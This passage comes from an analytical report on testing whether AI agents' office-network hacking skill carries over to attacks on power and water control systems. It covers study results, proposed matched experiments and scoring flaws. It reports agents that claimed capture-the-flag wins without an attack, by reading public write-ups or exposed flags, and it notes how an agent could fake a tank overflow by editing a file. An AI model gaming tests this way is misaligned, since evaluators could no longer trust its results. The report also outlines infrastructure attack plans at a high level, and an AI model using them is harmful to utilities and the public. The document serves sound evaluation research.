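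In an update published on 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) extended the index to 30 models and ranked Claude Opus 5 first. The index still covers only IT networks. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where Booz Allen lacked special access from their developers, so some low intrusion scores may reflect refusals.

The company also has a commercial interest in the index, which it launched together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product meant to disrupt AI attackers. It reported that its methods cut attackers' success by more than 95 per cent, but The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified that figure.

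### Frenos's planning tests

Frenos tested enough models, with enough attempts, to show large differences between models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covered the study for Axios on 21 October. Six of the ten models were leading commercial ones and four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Frenos did not name any of the ten.

According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian account, Frenos told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to arrange actions into a coherent sequence, and Frenos used a simulator to check whether that sequence would have reached the goal.

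The study's total of 16,980 tests overstates the evidence for its main result. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the total into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulated runs. The success rates below are for the complete plans, about 15 per cent of the total. Neither account explains how the simulated runs relate to the plans.

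| Models | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the plans equally, each model made 252 attempts. Chance could then easily explain the order of the top three, but not the gap between them and the rest.

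That gap seems much wider than the one AISI estimated in its July study, which put a leading open-weight model four to seven months behind the best models on IT hacking tests. The two findings may be compatible, because a single bad decision can make a plan fail. Suppose a hypothetical plan needs six correct decisions and errors are independent. A model that gets 98 per cent of its decisions right would produce a workable plan 89 per cent of the time. At 84 per cent the figure falls to 35 per cent, and at 61 per cent it falls to 5 per cent. A moderately weaker model could therefore have a very low planning score, and a moderate improvement could raise that score quickly.

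Oddly, three of the six leading commercial models did worse than an open-weight one. They might have been older or smaller, or have refused some of the tasks. Yeni Şafak attributes the difference between commercial and open-weight models to gaps in their safeguards. This seems backwards, because safeguards normally make a model refuse, which would lower the commercial models' scores.

The wide spread of scores could help test whether models that are good at IT hacking are also good at planning OT attacks, but the models are unnamed, so nobody outside Frenos can match their scores with IT results. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes the company's main product as a platform for simulated attacks on OT.

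Frenos distinguishes between coverage, the share of attack paths on which a model succeeds at least once, and consistency, the share of all attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds in one of ten attempts on every path has 100 per cent coverage and 10 per cent consistency. Booz Allen's eight objectives out of eight is a coverage figure, and the consistency in its test could be almost anything.

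### Why a workable plan is not a successful attack

Frenos found that models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed privileges they did not have. Either error can make the rest of a plan useless. For example, a model might plan to open the engineering workstation, raise the water tank's set point, and wait for the tank to overflow. If the attacker has no login for the workstation, the plan fails at its first step, and getting that login may take most of the work. A login page also stopped the intruder at Monterrey.

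A simulator can catch such errors only if it includes the relevant obstacle. If Frenos's simulated plant requires a login, a plan that takes the login for granted will fail there too. The 90 per cent success rate therefore depends on how completely the simulator represents a plant, and any obstacle Frenos left out could make a plan look better than it is.

Frenos also gave the models a list of available actions and an accurate description of the target, which a real attacker would have to work out. Key4biz stresses that the study did not show models discovering real targets or weaknesses by themselves. The tests are closer to the position of an intruder who has already spent weeks collecting files from engineering workstations and now has to decide how to use them.

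An agent with a correct plan can still fail to carry it out. If a plan has ten steps and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, it completes the whole plan only 35 per cent of the time. If it gets one independent second try at every step, that rises to 90 per cent. But it may not get a second try at a step that can trip the plant or ruin a controller.

Planning tests may underestimate agents in one respect, because an agent carrying out an attack can discover a missing step when something fails and then revise its plan. Booz Allen's model did this after it edited the wrong operator interface. A model that had to submit its whole plan in advance would have failed. Key4biz reports that Frenos used a relatively simple setup and that tools for adding context and feedback might improve the results, although the study did not measure this. A model's planning score could therefore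 be higher or lower than its success rate in a real attack.

The plans may be most useful to human attackers. A competent person could notice a missing login, correct the plan and carry it out, after spending less time learning how an unfamiliar plant works. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) quotes Steve Swick, a former security executive at American Electric Power, who compared the situation to a clock moving faster than ever before. Infobae says it is only a matter of time before free models make such attacks easier. That is plausible, but Key4biz is right that the study does not establish when, or whether, open-weight models will match the best ones.

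Very large attacks require much more than a path through one plant. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. GovAI estimates this would require a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. If each customer is counted as one person, the US blackout would involve roughly 12,000 times as many person-hours without power. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in such an attack and thinks the main constraint is operational, because an attacker would have to keep many sites out of action while staff tried to restore them. Neither Booz Allen nor Frenos tested anything like that.

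## How transfer could be measured directly

None of the tests described so far gave the same models comparable IT and OT tasks. CritBench had no matching IT tasks, Booz Allen's index had no OT scores, and Frenos did not name its models. To measure transfer directly, researchers would run the same models many times on both kinds of task, changing one condition at a time.

### One attack, started in two places

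An examiner could build a range from the example of the town's water system, with office machines, an engineering workstation, and a simulated tank that has its PLC and its float switch. Each model would then attempt the attack under four conditions:

- The agent starts in the office network, and the run ends when it controls the engineering workstation. This measures the IT stage.
- The agent starts on the engineering workstation and has to make the tank overflow. It has a command line and general hacking tools.
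- The start and the goal are the same, but the agent also has tools for industrial protocols.
- The agent starts in the office with all of these tools and has to get as far as the overflow.

An agent that starts on the workstation can't get stuck in the office network, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower in April. In every run, the examiner should give the agent the same logins and files, which should be those an intruder would have when they reached the workstation. If those files mention the float switch, the run tests less of the agent's knowledge of the process.

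The examiner also has to check that the boundary works. A setup error like the one on AISI's Zero Energy range, which gave the models more access than intended, would ruin the comparison. AISI plans to start agents both outside and inside the next version of Zero Energy, which resembles part of this design, but that test would run on an IT network.

The IT and OT tasks should be nearly the same except for the equipment. For example, changing a price in a shop's database so that an order goes through at the wrong amount is a fair match for changing a set point so that a tank overflows. In both, the agent must find where a number is stored, gain the access needed to change it, and make sure nothing later corrects it. The examiner can also match the hints and token budget, and roughly match the number of steps.

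Speed is harder to equalise. If the simulated tank runs at sixty times its natural speed, the agent sees the result of a change in a minute instead of an hour, and the test mostly measures what the agent knows. At natural speed, which is closer to what an attacker would face, the test also measures how well the agent copes with slow feedback.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes the IT stage in 60 per cent of its runs. When it starts inside the OT zone, it completes the OT stage in 30 per cent of runs without protocol tools and 55 per cent with them.

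The tools close 25 of the 30 percentage points, or 83 per cent of the gap, so most of the gap is due to tooling. A reader who saw only the first two figures might conclude that the model loses half its ability when it moves from IT to industrial control systems.

The first comparison was also uneven, because agents in IT tests usually have IT tools. In Zero Energy, the agents started on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking programs. An agent in a control network without protocol tools is in roughly the same position as an agent in an office network without Kali's programs.

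Tools can also supply knowledge. CritBench's tools, for example, had the message formats built in. To separate the effect of this knowledge from the tools' other benefits, the examiner could give some agents a protocol manual instead of the tools. If the manual helped as much as the tools did, the agents had mainly lacked facts. The distinction matters little to a plant owner, since attackers can get both manuals and tools.

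The fourth condition tests whether results on the separate stages predict results on whole attacks. If the agent completes 60 per cent of the IT stages and 55 per cent of the OT stages, it should complete about 33 per cent of the whole attacks. A result of 15 per cent would suggest that something goes wrong between the stages. For example, the agent might have used most of its token budget by the time it reaches the workstation.

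The table gives the number of runs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting each size of difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Comparison | Difference | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| IT stage (60%) and OT stage without protocol tools (30%) | 30 points | About 42 |
| OT stage without (30%) and with (55%) protocol tools | 25 points | About 60 |
| IT stage (60%) and OT stage with protocol tools (55%) | 5 points | About 1,530 |

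A study with 60 runs per condition could therefore show that tools matter, but not whether a gap between IT and OT remains once the agent has them. The 95 per cent interval for that gap would run from about 13 percentage points in favour of OT to 23 in favour of IT.

The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 60 runs in each of the first three conditions would cost about $30,000, so money is not the main obstacle. The runs would take nearly four months one after another, but an examiner can run copies of a simulated plant in parallel. Spreading the runs over several simulated plants would also be better, since 60 runs on one tank are weak evidence about a refinery.

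To learn whether IT scores predict OT scores across models, the examiner needs many models as well as many runs. With five models, the two rankings would have to agree perfectly for the correlation to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With ten, a rank correlation of about 0.65 would be enough. The examiner should also give the models an unrelated test, such as one in chemistry, to check whether general ability explains the correlation.

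### Human experts from both fields

A low OT score can mean that the agent is weak or that the task is very hard. Human experts can help tell which, but only if they come from both fields. The figures in this table are also invented.

| | IT stage | OT stage without protocol tools | OT stage with protocol tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| Security testers | 70% | 20% | 30% |
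| Control engineers | 10% | 60% | 65% |

The engineers' results show that the OT task is feasible. The testers do poorly on it even with tools, so they probably lack knowledge of controllers and tanks. The agent gains much more from the tools than the testers do, which suggests that it already had some of that knowledge. If the testers had been the only baseline, the examiner might have called the agent superhuman at OT, although it does worse than an ordinary engineer.

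RAND, a US research institute, has compared AI agents with people on ordinary hacking tasks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied how much AI helps people with such tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants generally struggled and that the benefit of AI was not statistically significant. Even technical users with chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work almost never succeeded on the harder challenges.

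Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same capture-the-flag challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

The agent used newer models than the participants had, and it could run commands itself while a chatbot could only advise. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Many participants were also novices, so the result doesn't show how the agent compares with professional testers, and the study provides no evidence about control engineers.

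Good human baselines take a lot of expert time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. An industrial version would also need a second group of experts who know OT, and they are harder to recruit because there are far fewer of them.

### Flags that agents did not earn

A comparison of IT and OT scores assumes that both scores are right. Two 2026 studies give reasons to doubt this for capture-the-flag tests.

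Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the step-by-step records of six models on 240 challenges. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9 per cent of the flags, the record showed a working attack. For another 10.9 per cent, the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. For the remaining 16.2 per cent, the record showed neither a working attack nor an accepted derivation.

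In one of the unsupported cases, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target because of a network fault. It found the flag in the contest organisers' public write-up and never attacked anything. Such lookups were rare. Milner and colleagues attribute 17 cases to memory or outside sources and 151 to exposed flags, for instance in a file the agent happened to read. Turning off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, would therefore remove only a small part of the problem.

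When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent, which their counts imply means percentage points. This correction is too harsh, because an agent that deduces the answer to a cryptography puzzle has solved it. Counting derived flags as well reduces the average fall to about 12 points.

Two language models made the judgements, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was also among the models tested. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 runs and agreed with the verdict on 93.5 per cent of the solves judged genuine and 86.7 per cent of those judged undemonstrated. Some verdicts are probably wrong, but errors at that rate would not account for the unsupported flags.

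The size of the correction depended mainly on the test and hardly at all on the model, which is the most worrying finding for a study of transfer. The correction averaged 11.4 points on one benchmark and 29.8 on another. If the IT tests leak flags and the OT tests don't, the difference between their scores is partly measurement error. In the worked example, removing 12 points from the IT score lowers it from 60 to 48 per cent, which would reverse the apparent gap with the 55 per cent for OT with tools.

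The correction also changed the order of the models. Across all the benchmarks, the rank correlation between original and corrected scores was only 0.60, so someone predicting only which model is best at OT could still start from the wrong ranking.

Reusing old challenges may also inflate agents' scores. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, CTFusion, on which agents solved 14.4 per cent of reused challenges but 6.3 per cent of those in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, but a matched study should still use new ones.

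Scores can also be too low. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, describes Tarun Koyalwar's study of how models attacked 54 web applications. The models often identified the right flaw but failed through a small slip, such as sending a malformed request or attacking the wrong machine. But in other cases they got in through exposed passwords or leftovers of the test itself, and the usual scoring recorded these as real exploits.

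Industrial tasks have their own shortcuts. If the range stores the tank's water level in an ordinary file, an agent could edit the file to make the tank appear to overflow without touching the pump. The examiner should check the simulated water as well as the reported number, and read the records of at least some successful runs.

One run can also contaminate the next. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by using progress a different model left on a target. A simulated network is easy to restore after each run, but on a physical testbed somebody has to reload the controller's program, return the settings to normal and drain the tank.

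### Adding defenders

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because agents now do too well against passive targets. They acknowledge that such tests are much more expensive and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

AISI reached a similar view in April. It planned ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, which it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), still had no staff or AI system responding to the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

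AI agents can also act as defenders. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending agent. In two scenarios, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the best defensive arrangement. On a more realistic enterprise network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent.

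A weaker defender did not always help. On the enterprise network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model, but it locked itself out and failed to change stolen passwords. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. All but one of the researchers work only for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, and the paper promotes defended ranges, so an independent replication would be useful.

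Much of this defence consisted of tightening the machines' settings within minutes, which a plant often can't do without an outage. A defending agent that locks out an operator could also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent.

Office computers usually run endpoint tools, which watch a single machine for suspicious behaviour. A PLC generally can't run these tools, and an old workstation on the OT network may not support current versions. An agent that moves from the office network into the OT network may therefore meet less protection on each machine.

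Traffic in a control network is much more predictable than in an office network. If a SCADA server polls a tank's PLC every five seconds, it sends 17,280 nearly identical requests a day. A request from a new sender, or a new program for the PLC outside maintenance hours, stands out. Office workers open new websites and files all day, so an unusual connection there is weaker evidence of an attack.

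This helps only if somebody watches the traffic, which most plants don't seem to do. It also helps less against an agent that uses the SCADA server to send the same commands an operator would, as Booz Allen's tests suggested. To recognise that attack, a defender also needs to understand the process well enough to question a command that raises the set point of a nearly full tank.

The response to an attack also differs. Office staff can disconnect a suspect laptop, but disconnecting the SCADA server leaves operators unable to see what the process is doing. They might switch to manual control or stop the process, and a stopped process may be all the attacker wanted. A defended industrial range should therefore score a shutdown separately, not simply as a win for the defenders.

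A matched study should add defenders to both the IT and OT tests, because they could lower the agent's score more in one than in the other, and scores from undefended tests would not predict that difference. Suppose, again with invented figures, that defenders lower the agent's IT score from 60 to 20 per cent. Its OT score might stay at 55 per cent if nobody monitors the control network, or fall to 5 per cent if somebody monitors it well.

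Exercises for human teams show that such a range is feasible. Computer Weekly reports that the SANS Institute built one with real industrial control systems and physical equipment for Locked Shields, a defence exercise for NATO members and their allies. Sixteen teams had to protect it during a live attack, and their decisions had physical effects on a model of a national power grid. Adding an AI agent to the attackers would provide much of what current tests lack, but the exercise happens only once a year, so it would produce very few test runs.

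### Industrial targets in scores and thresholds

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of leading AI models, has moved from single tasks to whole scenarios. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of simulated attacks that include employees who can be deceived and monitoring tools that respond to the intruder. The description mentions no industrial scenario.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains how the company scores the difficulty of such scenarios. For each step, the designers rate five capabilities from 0 to 10: finding flaws, developing exploits, reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and deceiving people. They then combine the ratings:

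step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

Here *c* is the rating for each capability, and subtracting 4 makes the score zero when all five ratings are zero. The hardest capability mostly determines the step score, so two ratings of 3.0 give only 3.7. Irregular combines the step scores in the same way, then adds as many as two points for the planning needed to coordinate the operation.

A study of transfer needs a score for each step, because step scores show where the difficulty is. But the current system does not include process knowledge among the capabilities it rates. For example, in one step an agent changes the set point so that the tank overflows. As a hacking task, this might deserve a 1 for reconnaissance and nothing else, for a step score of 1. If process knowledge were added as a sixth capability and rated 6, the step score would rise to 6.0. The current system could therefore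 label an industrial attack as easy even though most hackers would fail at its last step.

Irregular also leaves out physical components, meaning actions that require someone near the target, such as tapping a Wi-Fi network. This exclusion is reasonable for AI agents and does not rule out industrial targets, so the company could add process knowledge in a later version.

Developers' safety rules are no more specific about industry. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined its highest cyber level, Critical, partly by whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected "critical systems" without human help. A power station's control system would presumably count, but so might a bank's servers or a widely used operating system. A model could therefore reach that level without anyone testing it on an industrial controller. A model below that level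 could still be able to disrupt a water works that accepts commands without checking who sent them.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking and listed it as a capability to investigate. Both companies' later wording may differ.

The same question applies to system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. If a card includes results from tests on an industrial range, a reader can ask how many runs reached the control system and what the simulated plant contained. If it includes only capture-the-flag scores and results on corporate networks, any statement in it about power stations is inferred from IT results. A card's omission of industrial targets is not evidence that the model is harmless to them.
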